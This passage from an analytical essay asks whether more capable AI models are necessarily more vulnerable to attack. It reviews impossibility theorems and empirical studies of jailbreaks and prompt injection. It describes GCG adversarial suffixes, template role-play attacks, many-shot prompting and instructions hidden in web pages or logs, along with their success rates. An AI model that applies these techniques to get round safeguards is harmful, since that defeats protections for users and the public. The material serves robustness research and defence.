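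Zhang and colleagues also used the cosine to predict hallucinations (confident but false or unsupported statements) in a language model's answers to 500 mathematics problems. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the cosine scored 0.69, about the same as a simple measure of the model's confidence. The test involved no attacker, so the result isn't evidence about vulnerability.

### A budget that both quantities use

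A bound on the sum of capability and robustness can force a trade-off if both draw on the same limited resource. Suppose a controller sends a motor one of $M$ equally common commands as a three-bit message, and an attacker on the line can flip some of the bits. Turning one valid message into another takes at least $d$ flips. Let capability be $\ln M$, the information each command carries, and let robustness be $(d-1)\ln 2$.

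If we delete any $d-1$ bits, the valid messages must all remain different, because any two of them differ in at least $d$ places. The remaining $4-d$ bits can form only $2^{4-d}$ patterns, so $M \le 2^{4-d}$, or equivalently

$$\ln M + (d-1)\ln 2 \le 3 \ln 2 = 2.08$$

Coding theorists call this the Singleton bound. Three ways of choosing the valid messages reach it:

| Valid messages | Capability (nats) | Robustness (nats) | After one flip |
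|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 2.08 | 0 | The motor obeys a wrong command |
| 000, 011, 101, 110 | 1.39 | 0.69 | The motor can detect the error |
| 000, 111 | 0.69 | 1.39 | The motor can correct the error |

On its own, capability can reach 2.08, and robustness can reach 1.39. Adding these limits, as in the robot proof, would give a combined limit of 3.47 and allow both maximums at once. The Singleton bound rules that out, because the same three bits have to carry the command and protect it. A similar theorem for robot policies would have to identify a resource that both capability and robustness use up, and show that real policies are short of it. Even then, the tradeoff would hold only while that resource stayed fixed. For example, with five bits instead of three, the controller can send four commands and the motor can still correct any single flipped bit.

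## Do the impossibility proofs for language models establish the claim?

Unlike the information bounds, several proofs about language models show either that a prompt with a certain effect exists or that no defence of a certain kind can work perfectly. Such a proof supports the claim only if it connects the weakness to how useful the model is, so its variables must include capability.

### Prompts that bring out a rare behaviour

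In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) study behaviours that safety training has made rare but not eliminated. Within a framework they call Behavior Expectation Bounds, they prove that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompts can trigger it, and the probability increases with prompt length. They conclude that training which only weakens an unwanted behaviour does not protect against adversarial prompts.

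A model that mixes two components shows why length can matter:

$$P(\text{text}) = \alpha\,P_-(\text{text}) + (1-\alpha)\,P_+(\text{text})$$

Here $P_-$ behaves badly, $P_+$ behaves well, and $\alpha$ is the small weight of the bad component. Once the model has read a prompt $s$, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the bad component produces the rest of the text:

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

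Suppose each sentence of some prompt is $e^\beta$ times as likely under $P_-$ as under $P_+$. Then $n$ sentences multiply the odds by $e^{\beta n}$, and the bad component reaches a weight of $w$ when

$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{w}{1-w}\right]$$

With $\alpha$ at one in a million and $\beta = 0.5$, a prompt of 37 sentences gives the bad component a weight of 99%. Further training that cuts $\alpha$ to one in a billion raises the required length only to 51 sentences. Limiting prompt length is more effective, since with $\alpha$ still at one in a million, the weight after ten sentences is about 0.015%. If $\alpha$ is exactly zero, the weight stays at zero whatever the prompt.

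The conclusion depends on the assumption that context can make the behaviour more likely, because a positive probability is not enough by itself. Suppose a model ignores its prompt and misbehaves at random in one answer in a million, so that no prompt makes the misbehaviour more likely. In the mixture, this is the case $\beta = 0$, where the prompt carries no evidence about which component is active.

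None of the three numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $w$ measures capability. The closest is $\beta$, because a model that adapts strongly to its context may also learn better from examples in a prompt. Doubling $\beta$ to 1 would shorten the 37-sentence prompt to 19, and a developer would have to cut $\alpha$ to about $10^{-14}$ to restore the original length. If more capable models always had a larger $\beta$, the mixture would give some support to the claim, but that extra assumption would need its own evidence.

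Proving that a prompt exists also does little to establish how hard it is to find. In the example, the prompt has to be about 100 million times as likely under $P_-$ as under $P_+$. A prompt sampled from the good component meets that condition with probability at most one in 100 million, so an attacker would have to search for one deliberately.

### Inputs for every possible output

A function is surjective if every possible output has some input that produces it. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, are surjective when an attacker can choose the input vectors directly.

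A transformer turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a series of blocks. The usual design adds a correction to whatever enters:

$$g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

Layer normalisation, LN, rescales a vector to a limited size. Because $f$ is continuous and its inputs are limited in size, the correction never exceeds some number $M$.

In one dimension, suppose $M = 3$ and the attacker wants an output of 10. At $x = 7$ the output is at most 10, and at $x = 13$ it is at least 10. The output changes continuously, so it equals 10 somewhere in between. In higher dimensions, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For a target $y$, the function $y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ maps a sufficiently large ball into itself, so it has a fixed point $x^*$. Then $x^* = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x^*))$, so $g(x^*) = y$. A stack of surjective blocks is also surjective.

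This proof does not depend on what the network has learned. If $f$ is always zero, each block returns its input unchanged, so the network is surjective but computes nothing. Jiang and Haghtalab make the same point about the identity function, and describe their study as deliberately separate from the question of model capability. The theorem applies equally to capable and useless transformers, so it cannot show that capability makes a model vulnerable.

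The theorem also does not apply directly to prompts. A vocabulary has finitely many tokens, so all possible prompts could be written in one infinite numbered list. The possible output vectors are too numerous for any such list, so no prompt produces most of them. Some prompt might still produce a particular text, because many different vectors lead to the same token. A limit on input size can also rule out some outputs. In the one-dimensional example, an attacker who cannot use inputs above 5 cannot produce an output above 8.

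Language models also read their own output as they write. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that surjectivity fails when the first output vector becomes the next input. The second output is then the first plus a correction of limited size, so the model cannot produce a short vector followed by an extremely long one. But if a robot policy receives a new observation before each action, an attacker who controls the observations can choose each one to produce the next action. For a common design of this kind, Jiang and Haghtalab prove that almost any sequence of actions is possible, provided the observations can be arbitrary vectors.

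They also tried the idea on GPT-2, an early language model. They found input vectors from which its last layer produced a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, published years after the model was trained. They had to know the sentence already to find these vectors. As they point out, an attacker who already knows the output learns nothing secret from a language model, although forcing a robot to make a known movement could be dangerous.

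### A filter that leaves safe prompts alone

Developers can put a filter in front of a model to rewrite dangerous prompts. *The Defense Trilemma* gives each prompt $x$ a danger score $f(x)$, which changes continuously, and counts a prompt as safe if its score is below a threshold $\tau$. A filter $D$ would ideally have three properties:

- It is continuous, so similar prompts lead to similar rewrites.
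- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It turns every prompt into a safe one.

No filter has all three if the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece) and contains both safe and unsafe prompts.

The proof is short when a continuous path links a safe prompt to an unsafe one. Let $z$ be the first point on the path where the score reaches $\tau$. Every point $x$ before $z$ is safe, so the filter leaves it unchanged, and $D(x) = x$. As $x$ approaches $z$, $D(x)$ therefore approaches $z$. Since $D$ is continuous, $D(x)$ must also approach $D(z)$. Therefore $D(z) = z$, and the filter's output at $z$ has a score of exactly $\tau$, which does not count as safe.

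This point need not be harmful. Suppose each prompt is a number between 0 and 1, its score is that number, and $\tau = 0.5$. The filter $D(x) = \min(x, 0.5)$ is continuous, leaves safe prompts unchanged and never gives an output above 0.5. If "safe" meant "at most 0.5" instead of "below 0.5", the filter would have all three properties. If the model gives harmful answers only to prompts scoring above 0.6, the filter prevents all of them.

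A stronger theorem requires the score to rise steeply from $z$. Let $K$ be the filter's Lipschitz constant, and let $\ell$ be the largest ratio of the change in score to the distance the filter moves a prompt. The filter does not move $z$, so it can move a prompt at distance $r$ from $z$ by at most $(K+1)r$. This lowers the score by at most $\ell(K+1)r$. If the score rises from $z$ in some direction with a slope $G$ such that

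$$G > \ell(K+1)$$

then a whole region of prompts stays above the threshold. For the model Llama-3-8B, the paper estimates $G \approx 5$ and, for a hypothetical filter, $\ell \approx 1$ and $K = 1$. At a distance of 0.1 from $z$, the score can then be 0.5 above the threshold, and the filter can lower it by at most 0.2.

However, $\ell$ depends on the filter. The condition can hold only if the filter moves prompts in directions where the score changes slowly. If the filter moves them in the direction where the score falls fastest, $\ell$ is about $G$ or more, so the theorem does not apply.

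The tests in *The Defense Trilemma* show how much this matters. The researchers scored GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses on a grid of 82 kinds of prompt, of which 66 were unsafe. One simulated filter moved each prompt at an angle of 89.5 degrees to the direction in which the score falls fastest, so it moved almost sideways. The theorem predicted that at least 3 kinds would stay unsafe, and 68 did on a smoothed version of the scores. Other simulated filters moved prompts over the grid by a limited number of steps:

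| Largest move allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of prompt still unsafe | 66 | 55 | 47 | 29 | 3 | 0 |

These filters are not continuous, so the last column does not contradict the theorem.

For a continuous filter, the shape of the unsafe region can also force a real failure, however gentle the slope. For example, prompts might form a flat disc, with the unsafe ones in a smaller disc surrounded by safe prompts. The filter leaves the edge of the smaller disc unchanged. By a standard theorem of topology, a continuous map that keeps the edge of a disc fixed must cover the whole disc. Every unsafe prompt is therefore the filter's output for some input.

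A filter that replaces every unsafe prompt with the same harmless one avoids this problem because its output changes abruptly at the boundary between safe and unsafe prompts. The paper excludes most of what developers do to protect a model: discontinuous filters like this one, including blocklists and classifiers, as well as safety training, changes to the architecture, output filters, human review and systems that may reject a prompt.

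Prompts are sequences of separate tokens, with no continuous path from one to another. The paper therefore extends the measured scores to a continuous space, but the point $z$ may then fall between real prompts. For a finite set of prompts, it proves the weaker result that a filter that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes all prompts safe must give two different prompts the same output. If the filter turns an unsafe prompt $u$ into a safe prompt $v$, it must also leave $v$ unchanged, so both come out as $v$. The filter loses information, but that is harmless if the only thing lost is what the unsafe prompt asked for.

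None of these theorems includes the model's capability. The condition that safe prompts stay unchanged describes the filter, not how well the model answers them. A relaxed version allows the filter to change a safe prompt's danger score by up to some amount, such as 0.1, and proves that some output still has a score of at least $\tau - 0.1$. But the change in score doesn't measure lost usefulness, because a filter can reword a request without affecting the task and can also ruin the task while leaving the score the same.

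The researchers checked their theorems in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step of a proof. The files contain about 360 theorems and no unproved steps. This is strong evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions as formalized. Lean cannot confirm that prompts form a connected space, that real filters are continuous or that the score measures harm. The paper also includes a remark, which the researchers did not check in Lean, that the points scoring exactly $\tau$ have zero volume whenever $f$ has a finite Lipschitz constant. The remark is false for a score that equals $\tau$ throughout a region, but the main theorems do not depend on it.

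### Instructions and data in the same representation

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* looks for the cause inside the model. It assumes that trusted instructions and untrusted text share internal representations, and that nothing in the architecture permanently keeps them apart. It also assumes that decisions such as whether to refuse a request or use a tool come from these representations.

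The security property it studies allows such decisions to depend on what the untrusted text means but not on how it is written. For example, a request in English and its exact French translation should lead to the same decision. According to the theorem, no mechanism inside the shared representations can guarantee this for all inputs.

One part of the proof concerns guessing whether a representation came from an instruction or from untrusted text. If both sources are equally common, the best possible guess is wrong with probability

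$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two sources never produce the same representation and 0 if they produce the same ones equally often. With TV at 0.8, the best guess is wrong 10% of the time. The word "write" starts with the same vector in both kinds of text, so it is impossible to tell the source from that vector alone.

Later layers combine each token with its position and context, and the result might identify the token's source perfectly. The paper assumes that it does not. It supports this assumption by reporting a statistical distance between the two kinds of representation in one Llama model, but no such measurement can establish overlap, because two sets of points can lie very close together without sharing any.

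The other part of the proof concerns training. People can word the same request in infinitely many ways, and training covers only finitely many of them, so correct decisions on the training examples do not guarantee correct decisions on the rest. This is true, and it is why testing a classifier at a few thousand points could not distinguish Model A from Model B. But the proof's conclusion, that the security property fails for some untested wording, does not follow.

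A model that refuses everything has the security property and can have the assumed architecture. The same is true of a more useful model that bases its tool decisions only on the developer's instructions but uses all the text to write its answers. Its weights would have to cancel the effect of untrusted text on the tool decisions. The paper calls such weights pathological and makes assumptions that exclude them, but it states that the main theorem does not need those assumptions. The argument therefore shows that finite training cannot certify the property, but it does not show that every model with this architecture lacks it.

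The only link to capability is a remark that a model would be useless if its decision-making parts ignored the user's text. The theorem includes no measure of usefulness. It also doesn't cover architectures that process the two kinds of text separately, block untrusted text from certain computations, or leave decisions about tools to an outside program. To prove that avoiding the vulnerability reduces capability, someone would have to show that these alternatives are less capable. Similarly, the finding that a single internal direction governs refusal in some models would imply a trade-off only if useful abilities also depended on that direction.

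### When attackers and legitimate users send the same request

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who suspects that a coworker is trying to make them unhappy and asks what tactics to expect. Either a target of such behaviour or someone planning it could send this request.

If a model sees only the text, it has to treat the two people alike. Let $h(t)$ be the probability that it gives a useful answer to request $t$, and suppose that the answer is equally useful to both. Legitimate users send request $t$ with probability $p(t)$, and attackers send it with probability $q(t)$. Measure capability by how often legitimate users get a useful answer, and vulnerability by how often attackers do:

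$$C = \sum_t p(t)\,h(t), \qquad V = \sum_t q(t)\,h(t)$$

The same $h$ appears in both sums. If attackers copy the requests of legitimate users exactly, then $p = q$ and

$$V = C$$

for every model that sees only text. This is an identity of the kind that the saying needs, with no assumption about architecture or training.

If attackers do not copy legitimate users exactly, the model can do better by answering the requests that legitimate users send more often. The most it can gain is the total variation distance between the two patterns of requests, because

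$$C - V = \sum_t \left[p(t) - q(t)\right] h(t) \;\le \sum_{t:\,p(t) > q(t)} \left[p(t) - q(t)\right] = \mathrm{TV}(p, q)$$

and therefore

$$V \ge C - \mathrm{TV}(p, q)$$

For example, suppose there are three possible requests:

| Request | Share among legitimate users | Share among attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% |

Only request 1 is more common among legitimate users, by 40 percentage points, so TV is 0.4. A model that answers requests 1 and 2 has $C = 0.9$ and $V = 0.5$, the lowest possible vulnerability at that capability. A model that answers only request 1 has $C = 0.6$ and $V = 0.2$, and one that answers everything has $C = V = 1$.

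An attacker who knows which requests the model answers can do even better by always sending the one with the highest $h(t)$. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so vulnerability to this attacker is at least as high as capability. In the example, vulnerability rises from 0.5 to 1 for the model that answers requests 1 and 2.

Unlike the other bounds for language models, this one links capability to vulnerability, and it is tight. But it holds simply because a function always gives the same output for the same input, whether the function is a language model, a search engine or a printed table of answers.

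The bound also covers only a small part of what people mean by capability. It applies to dual-use requests, whose answers help an attacker as much as a legitimate user. A developer can make a model much better at translating poetry without changing $h$ for any of these requests. The vulnerability is also unusual, because the model may understand the request perfectly and answer it correctly. The equality does not apply to a prompt injection that makes a model obey a hidden instruction, which is a different failure.

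### Advice that both sides can read

The equality assumes that an answer helps both sides equally, but a clever model might find one that helps only the legitimate user. Mattsson and colleagues study this possibility in a zero-sum game, where an attacker gains whatever a defender loses. An adviser with unlimited computing power publishes advice that can be read by both players, whose own computing power is limited.

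Suppose the defender can guard only one of two sites, left or right. She loses 1 if the left site is attacked while unguarded, 3 if the right site is, and nothing if the attacked site is guarded. Her best strategy is to guard the left with probability 1/4 and the right with probability 3/4. Her expected loss is then 0.75 whichever site is attacked.

Once the attacker knows this strategy, he has to make the defender indifferent between guarding the two sites. If he attacks the left with probability $q$, she loses $3(1-q)$ on average by guarding the left and $q$ by guarding the right. Setting these equal gives $q = 3/4$.

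In a large game, the hard part is working out which options the best strategies use at all. Published advice for the defender reveals this, and the attacker then has only to solve a set of linear equations. Mattsson and colleagues prove that three things cannot all be true for the class of games they consider:

- The advice always lets the defender find her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker does not learn enough to find his.
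- Both players can read the advice and everything needed to interpret it.

The proof assumes that the attacker can compute everything that the defender can, and can also solve linear equations.

This conflict involves the adviser only if the attacker could not have found his strategy alone. That depends on a widely believed but unproved conjecture in complexity theory, roughly that some problems with fast algorithms cannot be solved much faster by many processors working in parallel. Mattsson and colleagues also give a version that depends instead on the conjecture that P is not equal to NP. In that version, a defender divides resources of different strengths between two targets, and her best strategy reveals whether an exactly equal division exists. The attacker needs to know this but might take far too long to work it out himself.

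In this theorem, "harm" means only that the attacker can find his best strategy, not that the defender loses more. In the game with two sites, a defender who follows the advice loses 0.75 on average whatever the attacker knows. If she guarded each site half the time, she would lose an average of 1.5 to an attack on the right. Public advice can therefore protect her even when it counts as maximally harmful. The theorem also has no scale for partial help or partial harm, and Mattsson and colleagues say it is unclear how to measure the trade-off in this model.

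In another model, the players lack information rather than computing power. Here the adviser can sometimes help only the defender by choosing what to reveal. Suppose there are four equally likely situations, A, B, C and D. In A and B, the defender wins if she makes the right choice, whatever the attacker does. In C and D, the attacker wins if he makes the right choice, whatever she does. The defender's chances of winning are:

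| What the adviser publishes | Chance that the defender wins |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 |
| The exact situation | 1/2 |
| The situation if it is A or B, otherwise only "C or D" | 3/4 |

The defender would also get 3/4 if she were told everything in private, so she loses nothing from selective publication, and it does not help the attacker. This game has no trade-off, even though both players read the same text. A similar proof for language models would have to show that useful answers cannot be separated in this way. They can be for some questions. Mattsson and colleagues report that a model asked to help only sincere users in the coworker case suggested keeping notes and talking to a trusted colleague.

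In games that are not zero-sum, an adviser who wants to help can even make the defender worse off. Suppose an attacker does not know whether a defender is strong or weak, and so makes only a minor attack. An adviser who can publicly prove that the defender is strong will do so, because that prevents the attack. But then the attacker takes the adviser's silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. In one numerical example, this lowers the defender's average payoff from 2 to $-3.5$. The adviser could avoid the problem by committing in advance never to reveal anything.

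### Information about the user

The equality $V = C$ no longer holds when the model, or the system around it, has information about the user beyond the text. Suppose legitimate users and attackers send identical requests, but the developer checks identities. If 95% of legitimate users and 2% of attackers pass the check, and the model answers only those who pass, then $C = 0.95$ and $V = 0.02$. Without the check, a model with $C = 0.95$ would also have $V = 0.95$. The check changes who gets an answer without changing the model's knowledge or skill.

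The inequality still holds if $p$ and $q$ describe the request and the result of the check together. TV is then 0.93 instead of 0, so vulnerability need only be at least $C - 0.93$. The developer is now limited by how well the check distinguishes the two groups.

Mattsson and colleagues list several ways to get such information. A company can give access only to approved users, as some developers do when they first release a powerful model. It can also encrypt advice so that only the defender can read it, or have the model ask follow-up questions that a genuine victim could answer more easily than an attacker. Attackers can respond by inventing experiences or behaving well for several conversations first. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the developer can verify and how much effort the pretence takes.

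Developers can also give different users different abilities. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a training method, GRAM, that puts dual-use knowledge into separate modules. In one experiment, the researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model on general text and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The developer can switch on any combination of modules for a given user, so two people can ask the same model the same virology question, one with the virology module on and the other with it off. Switching on several modules did not make the model perform worse. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the separation improved with size.

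## What do measurements of trained models show?

The theorems do not establish how capability and vulnerability vary among trained models. Researchers have measured both on the same models. In some tests vulnerability fell as capability rose, and in others it hardly changed. In a few tests, larger models were easier to attack.

### Larger language models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). They trained each model on 20,000 examples of a classification task, such as recognising spam, and attacked it by adding a few tokens to the end of the input. Their main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), starts with 10 arbitrary tokens and repeatedly replaces one, using the model's gradients to choose the replacement. They adjusted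 the strength of the attack for each task so that success rates would not all be close to 0 or 100%.

Their attack success rate, $S$, is measured only on examples that the model got right before the attack. With accuracy $C$, robust accuracy against this attack is therefore $C(1-S)$. Pythia showed a different pattern on each of the three tasks below. Each accuracy is the lowest among models of that size.

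| Task | Accuracy, smallest model | Accuracy, largest model | Attack success as size increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (is a film review positive?) | 86.1% | 95.5% | Falls from almost 100% to under 20% |
| WordLength (is the first word longer than the second?) | 87.6% | 96.0% | No clear change |
| Spam | 98.0% | 99.0% | Higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million |

On IMDB, the larger models were more accurate and much harder to attack, and robust accuracy rose from almost zero to more than 75%. On WordLength, accuracy improved by about eight percentage points with no clear effect on vulnerability. The spam result comes closest to supporting the idea that more capable models are more vulnerable, because one model was easier to attack than another less than one-fiftieth its size. But accuracy on spam had almost no room to improve, so this result relates vulnerability to size rather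 than capability.

Other studies that Howe and colleagues cite also disagree. Ganguli and colleagues (2022) found larger models generally harder to attack, though they compared only three sizes. Anil and colleagues (2024) filled long prompts with examples of bad behaviour and found that this attack often worked better on larger models. The two-component mixture of Wolf and colleagues would predict this result if larger models adapt more strongly to their context.

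Adversarial training had a clearer effect than model size. In each round, Howe and colleagues added 200 new attacks on the current model to the training examples. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, and to below 5% after more rounds. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

The protection was narrow, however. It carried over to a weaker attack called BEAST and, in larger models, mostly held when the attacker inserted the tokens 90% of the way through the text. When the attacker put them at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. If the developer doubled the computation spent on adversarial training, the attacker also needed less than double the computation to keep succeeding 2% of the time. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it might eventually reverse.

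### Competitions and government tests

People often find attacks that automated methods miss. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) analyses a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI hosted in March and April 2025 and that the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break rules in 44 simulated settings. In one setting, a shopping assistant had information that its user was 14 and had to refuse to buy a gun.

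About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded, and participants eventually got every model to break the rules in every setting. The success rate per user session was 12.7%. It was 5.7% when participants gave the model instructions directly and 27.1% when they hid instructions in other material, such as a web page or log file.

The researchers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one query per setting, models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of settings. With ten queries per setting, most models broke them in close to 100% of settings.

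One study compared each model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, with the average success rate of attacks transferred to it from other models. More capable models tended to be somewhat less vulnerable, but there were large exceptions. For example, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates, and GPT-4.5 did much better than GPT-4o on capability benchmarks without a comparable gain in robustness.

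*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* concludes that the correlation between capability and vulnerability is minimal or inconsistent, although its main text gives no coefficient. The sample of nineteen models is also small, and the models are not independent. Models from the same company often had the same weaknesses, so another model from that company adds less information than one from a different company.

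The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers leading language models released between 2022 and October 2025. The institute's summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, says it had evaluated more than 30 models since November 2023. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance* reports that safeguards had improved over time, but that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way and that protection varied between companies. If safeguards improved while models became more capable, capability alone does not determine vulnerability.

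### Why a correlation can mislead

Newer models usually differ from older ones in more than capability, and companies may also have given them more safety training. Suppose the attack success rate is

$$V = 0.2 + 0.4C - 0.5T$$

where $C$ is capability and $T$ is the amount of safety training, both on a scale from 0 to 1. An old model with $C = 0.5$ and $T = 0.2$ has a success rate of 30%. A new one with $C = 0.9$ and $T = 0.8$ has a rate of 16%. Anyone who compared only these two models would conclude that capability makes models safer. But in this example capability makes them more vulnerable, and a new model with the old amount of safety training would have a rate of 46%.

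Attackers also improve with practice. OpenAI's o3 joined the Gray Swan competition late, and the researchers warn that this may have inflated its attack success rate. Reusing old attacks can instead lower the measured rate for newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were not in the competition, so none of the 4,700 selected attacks had been developed on them, whereas some had been designed for the older models.

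The number of attempts can hide differences too. If each query succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ queries succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$:

| Success per query | 1 query | 10 queries | 100 queries | Average queries until success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100 |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | 100% | 5 |
| 60% | 60% | 99.99% | 100% | 1.7 |

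A test of 50 prompts with one query each would probably produce no successful attack on either of the first two models, although one is ten times easier to attack than the other. With 100 queries per prompt, the last two models look equally vulnerable. The average number of queries until success is different for each of the four models. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from failures, but testing with a fixed number of queries can still hide differences between models.

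### The cost of an attack

Queries also differ in how much computation they require. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured attacks in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. For each model and attack, they calculated the average computation per request at which half of the harmful requests had succeeded. They used 200 requests, up to ten attack steps and ten random seeds.

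The table compares GCG on Qwen2.5 with JailBroken, which puts a request into ready-made templates such as role play. It lists the compute each used in teraflops (here meaning $10^{12}$ operations).

| Parameters | GCG success | GCG cost | JailBroken success | JailBroken cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99% | 20 | 99% | 8 |
| 3 billion | 81% | 174 | 98% | 13 |
| 7 billion | 73% | 400 | 94% | 23 |

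JailBroken's success rate after ten steps hardly changed with model size, but the computation it needed almost tripled. For GCG, the computation needed rose 20-fold. Attacks with the same success rate can also differ in how much computation they need. On the base version of another model, Tulu 3, both attacks succeeded every time, but GCG needed 6.4 times as much computation as JailBroken to reach the halfway point.

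Much of the 20-fold increase comes from measuring attacks by the compute they use. Each GCG step runs the target model many times, and the compute per run is roughly proportional to the model's number of parameters. The largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest, so an attack with the same number of steps would use nearly 15 times as much compute on the largest model. The remaining factor of about 1.3 reflects extra resistance.

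An attacker who runs the target model on their own computers does need more computation to attack a larger model. This matters less if the attacker can develop the attack on a small model and then use it on a larger one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues developed GCG attacks on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried them on Qwen3-8B, 15% of the requests succeeded. Reporting the number of queries as well as the computation would therefore help when comparing capability and vulnerability.

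Comparisons between models of equal size avoid this problem. The developers of Tulu 3 released versions of an 8-billion-parameter model after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on choices between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on tasks whose answers a program can check. JailBroken gave these results:

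| Version | Success within ten steps | Cost to reach 50% (teraflops) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 9 |
| After SFT | 50% | 52 |
| After DPO | 67% | 41 |
| After RLVR | 90% | 26 |

The first training stage made the model much harder to attack, and the later stages undid part of that gain. The architecture and number of parameters stayed the same, so the differences come from training. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the later decline occurred because the preference data contained too few attacks and because the rewards in the last stage may have given refusals too little weight. They do not attribute the decline to greater capability.

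Which of two models is more vulnerable can depend on the attack. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with additional safety training. That training reduced the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the prompt after each failure, from 98% to 75%, but the success rate of the GCG attack rose from 36% to 67%.

### Image models with equal accuracy

Studies of image classifiers have found that more unlabelled training data and deeper or wider networks can improve robustness. According to Howe and colleagues, two later studies (Debenedetti et al., 2023; Bartoldson et al., 2024) derived scaling laws for adversarial training but concluded that scale alone would not solve the robustness problem.

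A more direct test of an identity is to compare models with the same accuracy. Liu, Sakuma and colleagues (2026) did this in *No Free Efficiency* by training networks on different parts of a dataset. They estimated how much each training image contributed to accuracy, then trained one network on a small set of the most valuable images and another on a larger set of the least valuable ones. They chose the set sizes so that both networks would be about equally accurate. They measured robustness as the average number of PGD attack steps at which a network still gave the right answer.

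| Dataset and network | Accuracy, least valuable images | Accuracy, most valuable images | PGD steps, least valuable | PGD steps, most valuable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.1% | 48.0% | 3.85 | 1.33 |
| CIFAR-10, Swin Transformer | 37.0% | 36.9% | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 36.1% | 36.2% | 20.89 | 10.46 |
| PubFig83 (faces), ResNet-18 | 44.0% | 44.3% | 2.34 | 1.30 |

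Each figure is an average over three training runs. In every pair, the accuracies differ by at most 0.3 percentage points, but one network withstands about two to four times as many steps as the other. Equal accuracy can therefore go with unequal vulnerability in ordinarily trained networks, as well as in the artificial example of models A and B. These networks are much less accurate than the best ones for these datasets, so the effect could be larger or smaller at higher accuracy.

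Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared networks trained from scratch with pre-trained networks that they adapted using less data. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 trained from scratch withstood 3.58 attack steps on average and the pre-trained one withstood 1.00, though both were about 68% accurate. They interpret their results as showing that efficient training makes networks more vulnerable. However, the sets of valuable and less valuable images differed in both size and content, so the experiment does not establish which caused the difference.

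### A proved bound and a regression in the same work

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, gives both a theorem about vulnerability and an empirical formula. The theorem covers attacks that make only small changes to an input. Let $R$ be the share of inputs for which no change within the budget alters the model's decision, and let $V$ be the share of attacks that produce an undesirable output. If the model never produces such an output without an attack, then

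$$V \le 1 - R$$

An attack that produces an undesirable output must have changed the model's decision, since the original output was acceptable. So it can succeed only on inputs where some allowed change alters the decision, and these are a share $1-R$ of all inputs. If the model already produces undesirable outputs for a share $\beta$ of unattacked inputs, the limit becomes $\beta + 1 - R$.

With the spam filter's threshold at 5, an attacker who can lower scores by up to 0.5 can get only one of the five spam messages through. For these messages $1-R$ is therefore 0.2, and the bound limits any such attacker to a 20% success rate. A spammer who rewrites each message completely could lower every score to 1, and every attack would succeed. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such rewrites exceed the budget it allows the attacker.

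Prompt injection is like the second case, since the attacker adds whole sentences. For such attacks, Maloyan proposes a formula to be fitted to data:

$$V \approx \min\left\{1,\ k\,(1 - R + \eta)^{\alpha}\right\}$$

Here $\eta$ is the average probability that an attack exceeds the budget, and $k > 0$ and $\alpha$ (between 0 and 1) are parameters to be estimated. Maloyan calls this relation a hypothesis and says the parameters can vary between families of models and attacks. His experimental chapter gives attack success rates but no fitted values for $k$ and $\alpha$.

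The formula makes a prediction that can be tested against his data. If prompt injection always exceeds the budget, then $\eta = 1$ and the expression in brackets is between 1 and 2. With one set of parameters for all models, the most vulnerable model can therefore have at most twice the success rate of the least vulnerable one.

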